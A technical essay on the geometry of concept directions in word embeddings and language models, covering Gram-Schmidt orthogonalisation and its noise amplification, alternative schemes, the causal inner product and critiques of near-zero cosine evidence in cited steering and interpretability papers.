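The artefact can reverse the apparent sign of a relation even in real triangles, which aren't equilateral. The invented cosines from the king query were 0.25 between *king* and *man*, 0.15 between *king* and *woman*, and 0.75 between *man* and *woman*. The differences king − man and woman − man then have a dot product of 0.15 and a cosine of 0.17, which looks as if royalty leans slightly female. Yet *king* itself leans male, since its dot product with woman − man is 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10. Subtracting *man* from *king* adds 0.25 to that dot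 product, which makes it positive.

One remedy is to use all four words for both directions:

royalty = king + queen − man − woman

gender = woman + queen − man − king

If the four words are unrelated and equally long, *queen* and *man* each contribute +1 to the dot product and *king* and *woman* each contribute −1, so it is zero. In general the dot product is |queen − man|² − |king − woman|², so the directions overlap only if the two diagonals of the figure differ in length. Using separate words for each concept, such as *sister* − *brother* for gender, also avoids the shared term.

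The same problem can arise with prompts. Deng (2026), in *GEMS*, built three steering directions for the model Qwen3.5-4B from short statements about empathy, accountability and minimalism, and subtracted the hidden state of the same base prompt, about a shutdown, from all three. The directions had cosines of 0.74 to 0.87 with one another. Subtracting a shared base prompt would produce cosines of 0.5 even if the statements were unrelated. The rest may reflect style, since the statements are all abstract and declarative while the base prompt is a business announcement. Deng interprets the overlap as a large common subspace that makes the directions interfere with one another, and uses Gram-Schmidt to remove it. This may be right for steering, but it leaves the shared contrast between statements and announcements in whichever direction is processed first. It would be better to start by subtracting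 a different prompt for each concept, one that expresses its opposite in the same style as the statement.

### How the remainder amplifies noise

Even when the overlap is genuine, subtracting it leaves a shorter vector. For two directions of length 1 with cosine c, we can write

r = c g + √(1 − c²) t

where t is perpendicular to g and also has length 1. Gram-Schmidt recovers t by subtracting c g and dividing by √(1 − c²). The division also enlarges any error in r that is perpendicular to g, because the subtraction doesn't touch it.

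The last column of the table shows the effect on a royalty direction in which the concept has length 1 and the noise has length 0.3. That is the amount of noise left after averaging 100 pairs in the earlier example. This direction has a cosine of 0.96 with the true one. The calculation treats g as exact.

| Overlap c | Length of remainder | Growth of errors | Cosine of remainder with the true remainder |
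|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.2 times | 0.94 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.7 times | 0.89 |
| 0.87 | 0.49 | 2.0 times | 0.85 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 3.2 times | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.1 times | 0.43 |

Errors in g make this worse, because the procedure subtracts c times an inaccurate vector. If the errors in both directions are equally large and independent, they grow by a factor of √(1 + c²) / √(1 − c²), which is about 10 at an overlap of 0.99.

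A bias common to all the seed pairs also takes up a larger share of the remainder than of the original direction. Suppose the royal word is the rarer one in every royalty pair, and that this adds a rarity component of length 0.5, perpendicular to gender. At an overlap of 0.87, the remainder contains 0.49 of royalty and 0.5 of rarity, so rarity has grown from a minor part of the direction to about half of it.

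Overlaps this large occur in practice. In *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026), Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues report a cosine of 0.87 between the directions for seeking power and for coordinating with other AIs in Llama 2 7B Chat. Other pairs are already almost perpendicular. The directions for seeking wealth and for favouring short-term rewards have a cosine of 0.028, so orthogonalising them would change very little.

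*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) gives similar figures for concepts that span several directions. It represents each concept by 20 axes and computes how much of their squared length remains after removing another concept's axes. Across five models, sentiment and depression keep 66.8% to 77.9% when one is removed from the other, and both keep 81.8% to 96.5% when political leaning is removed. For single directions, the share kept is 1 − c², so 66.8% corresponds to a cosine of 0.58, at which errors would grow by only about a fifth.

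### Many directions, and why the last ones can flip

With more than two directions, Gram-Schmidt can leave a short remainder even when every pair of directions has a low cosine. The remainder's length depends on how much of the direction lies in the space that the earlier ones span together.

In a 256-dimensional space, the vector whose coordinates all equal 1/16 has a cosine of only 0.0625 with each coordinate axis. But 256 × 0.0625² = 1, so the vector is entirely a combination of the axes, and Gram-Schmidt leaves a remainder of zero. *Forrelation* (Aaronson and Ambainis, 2014), a paper on quantum computing, deals with vectors of this kind, and a good part of its proof bounds how the small overlaps build up from one Gram-Schmidt step to the next.

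Randomly chosen directions lose length more gradually. In a space with d dimensions, a random direction keeps about 1 − k/d of its squared length after we remove k others. In a 300-dimensional embedding, it keeps about 95% of its length after we remove 30 others and 32% after we remove 270. A handful of unrelated directions should therefore cause no trouble, but a few hundred would.

Related directions can fail much sooner. Suppose we orthogonalise gender, royalty and a third direction for queens, queen − man. In a perfect parallelogram,

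queen − man = (king − man) + (woman − man)

so the third remainder would be exactly zero. In a trained embedding the parallelogram is only approximate, and the remainder consists of whatever makes it approximate, such as bees, rock bands and noise. Gram-Schmidt rescales this to length 1 like any other direction.

When Gram-Schmidt leaves only a small remainder, a small change in the seed pairs can reverse the result. Suppose gender is (1, 0, 0), royalty is (0, 1, 0), and one set of pairs gives a queen direction of (1, 1, 0.05). Subtracting the gender and royalty components leaves (0, 0, 0.05), which becomes (0, 0, 1) when scaled to unit length. If we replace a few pairs and get (1, 1, −0.05) instead, the queen direction moves by only 4 degrees, but the final result turns 180 degrees to (0, 0, −1), so the words that scored highest now score lowest.

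When directions are nearly linearly dependent, the last ones in the order are the most vulnerable, because Gram-Schmidt subtracts the most from them. Near-dependence also spoiled some of POLAR's coordinates.

### Rounding error is a different problem

Near-dependent directions also cause trouble for the computer's arithmetic. A computer stores each number to a limited precision, and when it subtracts two nearly equal vectors, the rounding errors become a large part of the small remainder. The output may then not be perpendicular. Carson, Lund and colleagues (2020), in *Block Gram-Schmidt algorithms and their stability properties*, measure this loss of orthogonality as

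‖I − QᵀQ‖

where the columns of Q are the computed directions and I is the identity matrix. The result is zero if they are exactly perpendicular with length 1. The loss depends on the condition number of the original set, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. For two unit vectors with cosine c, that is √((1 + c)/(1 − c)), or about 14 at 0.99.

The formulas above describe classical Gram-Schmidt, which computes every overlap from the original vector. Modified Gram-Schmidt subtracts one projection at a time and computes each new overlap from what is left. The two give identical results in exact arithmetic, but the modified version corrects some rounding errors. Its loss of orthogonality grows roughly in proportion to the condition number. Carson and colleagues note that the loss in the classical version can grow faster than the square of that number.

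The modified version can also lose orthogonality. In the experiments in *Householder orthogonalization with a non-standard inner product* (2021), both versions lost orthogonality as the condition number grew, but kept it when run a second time on their own output. *Reorthogonalized Pythagorean variants of block classical Gram-Schmidt* (2024) proves that, for the variants it studies, repeating the process reduces the loss to the level of ordinary rounding error, provided the condition number isn't too large for the precision.

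Rounding error hardly matters for a few concept directions. Deng used the classical formula on sets of three directions whose cosines averaged about 0.8, and afterwards the cosines averaged less than one millionth. Rounding deserves more attention with hundreds of directions, or if the program subtracts in the 16-bit numbers that many language models use.

More accurate arithmetic makes the output more nearly perpendicular, but it doesn't reduce noise in the seed pairs. In the queen example, the arithmetic was exact and the direction still flipped. A standard QR factorisation computes the same directions as Gram-Schmidt, except that some may have the opposite sign. A flip between two runs on the same seed pairs is therefore probably due to a sign convention, while a flip after changing the seed pairs may mean that the remainder left after subtraction is only noise.

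### The alternatives on the same example

Other schemes divide the overlap differently. The table shows their results for g = (1, 0) and r = (0.8, 0.6). The two leak columns give the royalty score of a word that lies along the original g and the gender score of a word that lies along the original r.

| Scheme | Gender direction | Royalty direction | Cosine with originals | Leak, g to royalty | Leak, r to gender |
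|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gram-Schmidt, gender first | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Gram-Schmidt, royalty first | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 and 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Symmetric | (0.89, −0.45) | (0.45, 0.89) | 0.89 and 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Joint projection | (0.6, −0.8) | (0, 1) | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Partial projection, half, gender first | (1, 0) | (0.55, 0.83) | 1 and 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
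| Oblique coordinates | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |

**Symmetric orthogonalisation.** Per-Olov Löwdin introduced this method, which is now common in quantum chemistry. It moves all the directions at once and by equal rules. Put the original directions in the columns of a matrix C and their dot products in an overlap matrix O. The new directions are the columns of

E = C O^(−1/2)

Here O has ones on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 1.8 and 0.2. Replacing each eigenvalue with one over its square root and reassembling the matrix gives 1.49 on the diagonal and −0.75 elsewhere. The new gender direction is 1.49g − 0.75r = (0.89, −0.45), and the new royalty direction is 1.49r − 0.75g = (0.45, 0.89). Each direction has turned outwards by 26.6 degrees, widening the angle between them from 37 to 90 degrees.

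Torun notes that the order of the vectors doesn't matter in this method, and that no other set of perpendicular unit vectors has a smaller sum of squared distances from the originals. In our example that sum is 0.42, compared with 0.80 for Gram-Schmidt in either order. *LOCU* (2026) uses the method to combine model updates from different rewards and constraints during training, so that their order doesn't affect the result.

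In *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (2015), Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer compared sequential and symmetric methods for removing the correlations between four measurements of 150 iris flowers. They checked how well each new variable still matched its original. The algebra is the same as for directions, with correlations in place of cosines.

| Measurement | Sequential (Cholesky) | Symmetric (ZCA-cor) |
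|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Sepal width | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Petal length | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Petal width | 1.00 | 0.74 |

The sequential method starts from petal width and keeps it exactly, but the new "petal length" has a correlation of only 0.27 with the original. Kessy and colleagues point out that this method relies on an implicit ordering of the variables, which suits measurements over time. They recommend the symmetric method when the new variables should stay as close as possible to the original ones.

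In our example, neither direction keeps its exact meaning after symmetric orthogonalisation, and each still has an overlap of 0.45 with the other concept's original direction. The method doesn't reduce the total noise either. If g and r have independent errors of the same size outside their common plane, Gram-Schmidt multiplies the errors by 1 and 2.13 at an overlap of 0.8, while the symmetric method multiplies both by 1.67. The squares of these factors add up to 5.56 in both cases, so the symmetric method only spreads the error evenly. That can be worse than Gram-Schmidt if we care mainly about one of the original directions.

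**Joint projection** subtracts from each direction everything that lies in the span of all the others. In *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026), Shou and Guan used it to study jealousy. They extracted directions for the superiority of a rival and for how much the contested skill matters to a person, along with one for the day of the week, which should have no effect on jealousy. For each direction v they computed

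z = (I − P)v

where P projects onto the span of the other directions, and then rescaled z to length 1. Shou and Guan call the result the factor's unique effect.

Joint projection gives the same result in any order and removes both leaks in the table. But each new direction is perpendicular only to the *original* versions of the others, not to their new versions. With two directions, the cosine between them changes sign, here from 0.8 to −0.8, so they partly cancel when both are added to a hidden state. Every direction is also now a remainder, so noise amplification affects all of them. If superiority and relevance really do share something that contributes to jealousy, joint projection removes it from both.

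*ConceptBasis* makes a similar adjustment at an earlier stage. It estimates all the concept directions together by regression on all the labels, so each direction reflects one concept's effect with the others held fixed. This requires examples labelled for every concept, which ordinary seed pairs don't supply.

**Partial projection.** Instead of subtracting the whole overlap, we can subtract a fraction λ of it:

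r − λc g

With λ = 1/2, royalty becomes (0.4, 0.6), or (0.55, 0.83) after rescaling. Its cosine with gender falls from 0.8 to 0.55, and its cosine with the original royalty direction is 0.94. Keeping some of the overlap can be useful because part of it may be legitimate. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025), for example, reports that strict orthogonality between personality traits made steering much less effective. However, someone has to choose λ, and the geometry doesn't determine the right value.

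Dev, Li and colleagues designed a more elaborate version in *OSCAR* (2020) to separate gender from occupations, in response to methods that remove the gender direction from every word vector. Such a removal lowered the probability a language-inference model gave to "a woman sold a watch" following from "a matriarch sold a watch" from 97% to 16%, because it also erased the correct association between *matriarch* and *woman*.

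OSCAR keeps the gender component but rotates it within the plane spanned by the gender and occupation directions. It holds occupation fixed and turns gender until the two are perpendicular. Other words turn by an amount that depends on their position in the plane, and everything outside the plane stays the same. In our example, with g fixed, r turns by 53 degrees to (0, 1), and a word halfway between g and r turns by half as much. Because the angles differ, four words that formed a parallelogram may no longer form one, so an analogy that worked before may fail afterwards.

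### Keeping the directions and solving for coordinates

It is also possible to leave the directions alone and, as POLAR does, solve for how much of each one a word contains:

x = αg + βr + rest

where the rest is perpendicular to both. For two unit vectors the solution is

α = (x · g − c x · r) / (1 − c²)

and β is the same with g and r exchanged. A word at (1.8, 0.6) has a dot product of 1.8 with both directions, but its coordinates are α = 1 and β = 1, since g + r = (1.8, 0.6). A word along g has coordinates 1 and 0, so the leak is gone while the directions keep their original meanings.

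Ogasawara and colleagues apply this to steering. They put the k steering directions in the columns of a matrix U, find a perpendicular basis Q for the space they span, and compute V = QᵀU. The coordinates of a hidden state x are then

z = V⁻¹Qᵀx

The program changes the chosen coordinates, converts them back, and leaves the part of x outside the span unchanged. The basis Q could come from Gram-Schmidt, but the order in which Gram-Schmidt takes the directions doesn't affect z, because Q is only an intermediate step in the calculation. The coordinates are described as an orthogonal space, and each concept does have its own axis there, but the angles between the directions in the model's own space don't change.

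The oblique coordinates help only when we set a coordinate to a chosen value. Adding α to the gender coordinate changes the hidden state by αg, exactly as ordinary steering does. Suppose we start at (0, 0) and want both dot products to equal 1. Setting the gender dot product first moves us to (1, 0), and setting the royalty one then moves us to (1.16, 0.12), where the gender dot product has risen to 1.16. In the reverse order, the royalty dot product rises instead. If we set both oblique coordinates to 1, we reach (1.8, 0.6) in either order. Ogasawara and colleagues prove that the order never matters for this operation, as long as no direction is a linear combination of the others.

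The coordinates are as sensitive to noise as the remainders are, because the formula for α divides by 1 − c². The gender coordinate is the score on the joint-projection direction divided by √(1 − c²), so the two schemes rank words identically when we read a concept. They differ when we steer. Adding the joint-projection direction (0.6, −0.8) lowers the royalty coordinate by 1.33 but leaves the dot product with royalty unchanged. Adding g raises that dot product by 0.8 but leaves the royalty coordinate unchanged.

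Changing coordinates also doesn't add examples that the data lack. Ogasawara and colleagues plotted hidden states for warmth and sycophancy, and even after the conversion, the region for warm but not sycophantic text was mostly empty. A program can set the coordinates to any combination, but the result may be a hidden state that the model has rarely or never produced on its own.

### Checks to run on perpendicular directions

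Before orthogonalising, it is worth listing the words or prompts that appear in more than one seed set, and replacing them where possible.

The next check is to run Gram-Schmidt in every order. Three directions have 6 orders and five have 120, so this takes a computer almost no time. For each concept, we can report the lowest cosine between any two of its versions, which is 0.6 for both g and r in the example. If a finding about royalty holds only when royalty goes first, the finding may depend on the part that royalty shares with gender.

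Any report should give the length of each remainder before rescaling, because rescaling hides it. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) gives such figures for a direction that steers models towards analogies. At high strength, the direction made the model repeat "imagine", so the paper removed the output directions of "imagine" and several similar words from it. This shortened the vector by 1% to 5%, which the paper takes as confirmation that the direction is mostly about meaning rather than particular words. The figure does show that the remainder is long enough to be stable. But removing a component a tenth as long as the vector shortens it by only 0.5%, so small losses are easy to get, and the remaining vector could still contain the directions of other words that nobody tested.

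A remainder's length shows how reliable it is only when compared with the noise. The simplest way to check is to split the seed pairs into two random halves, repeat the whole procedure on each half, and compute the cosine between the two versions of each final direction. For the royalty direction in the noise table at an overlap of 0.95, the original directions from the two halves would have a cosine of about 0.85, but their remainders would have a cosine of only about 0.35. Repeating the split many times also shows which directions change sign. With few pairs, drawing new sets of the same size with replacement makes better use of the data.

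## What perpendicular means depends on how angles are measured

Gram-Schmidt makes directions perpendicular according to the ordinary dot product. Using the dot product is hard to justify in a language model, because we can change the angles between concept directions without changing the model's output.

### The same model with different angles

Suppose we halve the first coordinate of every unembedding vector in a language model and double the first coordinate of every final hidden state. The two changes cancel in the dot products that score the tokens, so the probabilities stay the same.

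In the invented example below, the gender direction is *queen* − *king* and the royalty direction is *king* − *man*. The hidden state's dot product with the gender direction is the log of the ratio of *queen*'s probability to *king*'s as the next word. Its dot product with the royalty direction is the same quantity for *king* and *man*.

| First coordinate of word vectors | Gender | Royalty | Hidden state | Log-ratios | Cosine of gender and royalty |
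|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (1, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0.6 |
| Halved | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| Quartered | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, −1) | (4, 1) | 3 and 1 | −0.6 |

The model behaves identically in all three rows, but the gender and royalty directions overlap in the first, are perpendicular in the second and partly oppose each other in the third.

The same trick works with any invertible matrix A, if we replace each unembedding vector u and hidden state h by

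u → Au and h → (Aᵀ)⁻¹h

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, point out that the training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it can't prefer one of these versions to another. They conclude that there is no obvious reason for ordinary cosines between concept directions to mean anything. (Training might still favour some coordinates in practice, for example because of the random numbers it starts from.)

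The dot product of a hidden-state direction with the difference between two words' unembedding vectors is the same whichever coordinates we choose. It gives the change in the log-ratio of the two words' probabilities when we add the direction to the hidden state. Only comparisons within one space, such as between two unembedding differences, depend on the coordinates.

### Letting independent concepts set the angles

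Park and colleagues use meaning to choose between the versions. They propose that two concepts should be perpendicular if they are causally separable, that is, if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, since *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine* cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word can't change in both ways at once.

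This calls for a different inner product, the general name for a rule that, like the dot product, assigns lengths and angles. To find one, Park and colleagues assume that if we draw a token at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. From this they derive the causal inner product

⟨v, w⟩ = vᵀ Σ⁻¹ w

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with each token in the vocabulary counted once. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, Σ⁻¹ simply divides each product by the variance of that coordinate. Suppose the variances in the first row of the table are 4 and 1. The inner product of gender and royalty is then

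(2 × 2) / 4 + (1 × −1) / 1 = 0

Whitening gives the same answer in two steps. It multiplies every unembedding vector by Σ^(−1/2), which gives the vectors equal variance in all directions, and then uses the ordinary dot product. In the example, the multiplication halves the first coordinate, which leads to the second row.

The formula also converts a direction g in the unembedding space into a steering direction, Σ⁻¹g. For gender, this is (0.5, 1). Adding it to a hidden state raises the *queen*–*king* log-ratio by 2 and leaves the *king*–*man* log-ratio unchanged, since 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. Adding the original gender direction, (2, 1), would raise the two log-ratios by 5 and 3 respectively.

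The assumption doesn't determine a unique inner product, because it leaves one free number per dimension. The model that Park and colleagues tested has 4,096 of these numbers, and they set them all to 1 without a principle for doing so. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) likewise describes whitening as a choice of how to measure angles, but it whitens the hidden states instead of the unembedding vectors. The two choices can conflict. In our example, halving the first coordinate of the unembedding vectors doubles that of the hidden states, which could leave the hidden states spread less evenly than before.

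### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues tested the formula on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. They used 22 relations from BATS, four pairs of languages, and a contrast between frequent and infrequent synonyms, such as *bad–terrible*. They kept only words that are single tokens, which left between 4 and 63 word pairs per concept.

They first checked that the directions exist. For each word pair, they averaged the differences of the concept's other pairs and measured how far the held-out difference extended along that average. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the held-out differences aligned with the average much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts, as in *bus–seats*.

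They then computed the causal inner product for all 351 combinations of two concepts. Most values were close to zero. The ten verb relations overlapped with one another, as did the language pairs, and capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that French–Spanish is the exception because the two languages have similar rules for capital letters, while German capitalises all nouns.

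The ordinary dot product also worked surprisingly well in LLaMA-2, with most separable concepts nearly perpendicular. But it showed large overlaps between the frequency contrast and many other concepts, which the causal inner product reduced. The causal inner product also increased the overlap of English-to-French with French-to-German and French-to-Spanish, as we would expect for concepts that share a language. In Gemma 2B, the causal inner product still reflected meaning, but the ordinary dot product didn't.

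They tested steering much as Nguyen and Leng did, by adding the steering direction for gender to LLaMA-2's last hidden state on texts it would continue with *king*. This raised the probability of *queen* relative to *king* but barely changed that of *King* relative to *king*. After "Long live the", *queen* became the most likely next word at half the maximum strength they tried. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", *queen* never became the most likely next word, but *woman* did.

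### Why a cosine near zero is weak evidence

Most of those 351 values would have been close to zero even if the 27 directions had been random. To see why, take two random vectors of length 1 in d dimensions and turn the space so that the first is (1, 0, …, 0). Their cosine is now just the first coordinate of the second vector, x₁. The squares of that vector's coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so

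average of x₁² = 1/d

Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the average cosine is zero and its typical size is 1/√d.

| Dimensions | Typical cosine of two random directions |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 300 (word2vec) | 0.058 |
| 2,048 (Gemma 2B) | 0.022 |
| 4,096 (LLaMA-2 7B) | 0.016 |

In LLaMA-2, about 95% of random pairs have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. A direction computed from four word pairs may be mostly noise, which would make it nearly perpendicular to most other directions. Directions that represent nothing could therefore produce the same near-zero causal inner products that *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) takes as a sign that concepts are approximately separable.

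Whitening makes the problem worse. If vectors have variances λ₁, …, λ_d along perpendicular axes, the typical cosine of two unrelated ones is roughly

√(λ₁² + … + λ_d²) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

The typical cosine between unrelated vectors is smallest, at 1/√d, when all the variances are equal, and whitening makes them equal. In 4,096 dimensions, if one dimension has a variance of 1,000 and the rest have a variance of 1, unrelated vectors have typical cosines of about 0.20. Whitening shrinks these to 0.016, whatever the words mean. If word frequency accounts for a lot of variance in LLaMA-2, this effect could explain why whitening reduced the overlaps of the frequency contrast.

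The larger values are better evidence. Random directions wouldn't produce overlaps as large as those among the verb relations or among the language pairs, and general shrinkage can't explain why the overlap between English-to-French and French-to-German increased.

### Nested categories and nonsense categories

The argument over this baseline intensified with a follow-up paper, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), which extended the theory to categories with no natural opposite, such as *animal*. A category's vector should have the same dot product with every word in the category and zero with all other words. The theory then predicts that the vector for *animal* is perpendicular to the difference *mammal* − *animal*, because making a text more about animals shouldn't change the odds of it mentioning a mammal rather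 than a bird.

They took 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and estimated a vector for each in Gemma 2B after whitening. The cosines between parent vectors and child-minus-parent differences were close to zero, as predicted.

In 2024, critics re-ran the code on categories made of random words and still found right angles. The right angles also appeared for the animal categories when random numbers replaced the trained unembedding vectors. The vectors for *joy* and *sadness* were also roughly perpendicular, though the critics had expected them to point in opposite directions.

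Nesting alone can produce these right angles. Take six tokens whose vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and let the parent category p be the average of all six and the child category c the average of any three. Then

c · p = 3 × (1/3) × (1/6) = 1/6 and p · p = 6 × (1/36) = 1/6

so (c − p) · p = 0, whichever three tokens we choose. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all its token vectors exactly perpendicular, and every invented hierarchy would pass the test. Gemma 2B has 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, but random vectors in so many dimensions are close enough to perpendicular for the argument to hold approximately.

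The complaint about *joy* and *sadness* seems weaker. Each vector separates words for its emotion from the rest of the vocabulary, and a text about emotions can make both kinds of word more likely. To steer from one emotion to the other, we would use the difference between the two vectors, which reverses direction when we swap them.

The published version of the paper includes controls for the other complaints. Park and colleagues first replaced each category's parent with a random category, and the cosines moved far from zero. This rules out only the simplest explanation, since the cosine between c − p and p is −0.71 even for two unrelated vectors of length 1. It is negative because p is part of both vectors being compared, as *man* was in king − man and woman − man.

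Shuffling the vectors among the tokens is a stricter control, since it keeps the nesting but destroys the meaning. With all the words included, the shuffled vectors still gave right angles, so the critics were right that nesting alone can produce them. Park and colleagues then estimated each category from its own random 70% of words, so that a child's words were no longer all among its parent's. The cosines stayed near zero for the real vectors but fell to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. Repeating the six-token calculation with such samples gives −0.24 for a child half the size of its parent, so −0.2 is about what meaningless vectors should produce. The real vectors stay closer to right angles because the words left out of a sample resemble the words in it.

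A test on held-out words shows this more directly. When Park and colleagues estimated a category's vector from 70% of its words, the other 30% had nearly the predicted dot product with it, while random words had a dot product near zero. After shuffling, the held-out words also had a dot product near zero. Sibling categories such as *mammal* and *bird* had substantial cosines with each other, which vanished after shuffling. The evidence that Gemma's unembedding vectors reflect WordNet's categories is therefore good, but it comes mostly from vectors that aren't perpendicular.

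Park and colleagues also steered with the difference between two categories. Adding a vector of length 1 pointing from *plant* to *animal* raised the log-ratio of animal words to plant words by 5.1 on average. The log-ratio of reptile words to mammal words changed by an average of −0.06, with a standard deviation of 1.2. An unrelated direction would also produce an average change of zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 for whitened vectors, so the lack of a side effect is unremarkable. The size of the intended effect is remarkable, although they measured it on the same words they had used to estimate the direction.

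*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) supports whitening with a test that doesn't rely on right angles. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks vectors down into many features, few of which are active at once. When trained on unembedding vectors without whitening, it found features with no coherent meaning, though what counts as coherent is a matter of judgement.

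### Real and randomised covariance directions

If the covariance matrix captures how a model organises meaning, whitening should help carry concepts from one language to another. *Concepts Whisper* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) tested this on 17 models with up to 14 billion parameters, from families including Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2. The usual method, Procrustes alignment, finds the rotation that best matches one language's vectors to the other's. The paper compared it with a version that whitens both sets of vectors first.

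Their control is better than random vectors. A covariance matrix consists of a set of perpendicular directions (its eigenvectors) and the variance along each (its eigenvalues). They built fake matrices with the real variances but random directions, which whiten just as strongly but along axes unrelated to the model. They tested the real and fake matrices on four language pairs in each of the 17 models, and repeated the fake test with five sets of random directions.

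Whitening with the real matrix beat plain alignment in 50.3% of comparisons, and whitening with the fake ones did so in 51.0%, a difference far from significant (p = 0.95). For the three language pairs without English, the rates were 49.2% and 50.9%. All four rates are close to 50%, so whitening had hardly any benefit over plain alignment. Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit comes from damping the high-variance directions and not from the particular directions in the matrix.

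The result is evidence against one use of the causal inner product. It doesn't test whether separable concepts are perpendicular, or whether Σ⁻¹g is a good steering direction. It may also depend on the constant of 0.1 that Acharya and colleagues added to the variances to keep the inversion stable. If 0.1 is large compared with the variances, neither the real nor the fake whitening has much effect.

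### High-variance words and low-variance hidden states

While computing these matrices, Acharya and colleagues noticed a pattern in where concepts lie. They ordered the directions of each model's unembedding covariance from highest to lowest variance and measured how a concept direction's squared length was spread over them. Their score is positive if the concept lies mostly in high-variance directions and negative if it lies mostly in low-variance ones. They computed it for the 27 concepts from the LLaMA-2 experiment, once with differences between final-layer hidden states and once with differences between unembedding vectors. For four models they also scored random pairs of tokens:

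| Model | Hidden-state contrasts | Unembedding contrasts | Random unembedding pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | −0.356 | +0.046 | −0.095 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.140 | +0.103 | −0.124 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.389 | +0.073 | −0.117 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | −0.436 | +0.056 | −0.071 |

All 17 models had negative scores for hidden-state contrasts, with an average of −0.282. Adding 15 more relations from BATS, such as animals and their young, barely changed the result. The average score fell from −0.009 at the token embeddings to −0.171 after the first layer and about −0.3 halfway through the layers.

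The headline average exaggerates the effect because random directions also score below zero. A random direction spreads its length evenly, while most of the variance is in relatively few directions. The concepts scored only 0.082 lower on average than matched random directions, and scored lower in 13 of the 17 models. The exceptions were both Llama 3.2 models, Mistral 7B and OLMoE.

This also weakens one of the paper's replications. Subtracting two hidden states might cancel high-variance components that the words share, so Acharya and colleagues repeated the measurement with sparse autoencoder features and linear classifiers, neither of which involves subtraction. Both gave negative scores, but the classifiers in Qwen 2.5 3B averaged −0.185, close to the −0.175 for random directions in that model. The autoencoder features scored −0.19 to −0.28 in three models, which seems somewhat more convincing.

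The contrast between the two kinds of vector fits the theory of Park and colleagues better than the language test does. Their steering formula, Σ⁻¹g, divides each component of an unembedding direction by its variance, so a hidden-state direction for the same concept should lean more towards low-variance coordinates. In the two-coordinate example, the high-variance coordinate accounts for 80% of the squared length of the unembedding direction (2, 1), but only 20% for the hidden-state direction (0.5, 1). The match is only qualitative, and other mechanisms could produce it.

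Acharya and colleagues propose that the high-variance directions mainly carry grammar. They trained classifiers to recognise parts of speech from the top or bottom tenth of the directions. On English text, the top tenth did better in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. The bottom tenth did better in both Qwen 2.5 models, and in both models they tested on Chinese.

They also steered five models with the high-variance or low-variance part of each concept direction and measured how much worse they became at predicting ordinary text. At one steering strength, the high-variance part raised Gemma 2 2B's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) by 4.8% and the low-variance part raised it by 1.8%. The high-variance part raised perplexity significantly more in four of the five models, but not in Mistral.

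But Acharya and colleagues counted only settings in which neither part raised perplexity by more than 1,000%. They chose that limit after running the experiment, and 13 of the 30 settings met it. Each measurement used only ten Wikipedia passages. They also didn't test whether the low-variance part still changes the concept, so a smaller disruption might only mean a weaker intervention. All the concepts are contrasts between words, mostly single tokens, so the findings may not extend to a concept like honesty.

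### Angles that change with the text

The causal inner product applies only to the last layer, where the model takes dot products of hidden states with the unembedding vectors. For hidden states in general, *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes an "atomic" inner product, defined so that the basic units of a model's representations are perpendicular. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that angles between representations centre near 90 degrees under this inner product, while a shared dominant direction distorts the angles under the ordinary one. This shows that the atomic inner product removes the shared direction, but it isn't evidence that the units are meaningful, for the same reason that near-zero cosines weren't.

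Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), including some of the researchers behind the causal inner product, have since argued in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that no fixed inner product is enough. They measure the distance between two hidden states by how much the resulting probabilities differ, so the same change in hidden state can be large after one text and negligible after another.

Their steering method works on the average unembedding vector, weighted by the probabilities the model currently assigns:

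φ(h) = Σ_y p(y | h) u_y

Ordinary steering adds a classifier's weight vector w to the hidden state h. Park and colleagues propose dual steering, which looks for a new hidden state whose φ has moved by a multiple of w. They prove that a hidden state has this form if it reaches a chosen classifier score with the least possible change in the output probabilities. They assume that the classifier already captures the concept, and the guarantee is useful only to the extent that it does.

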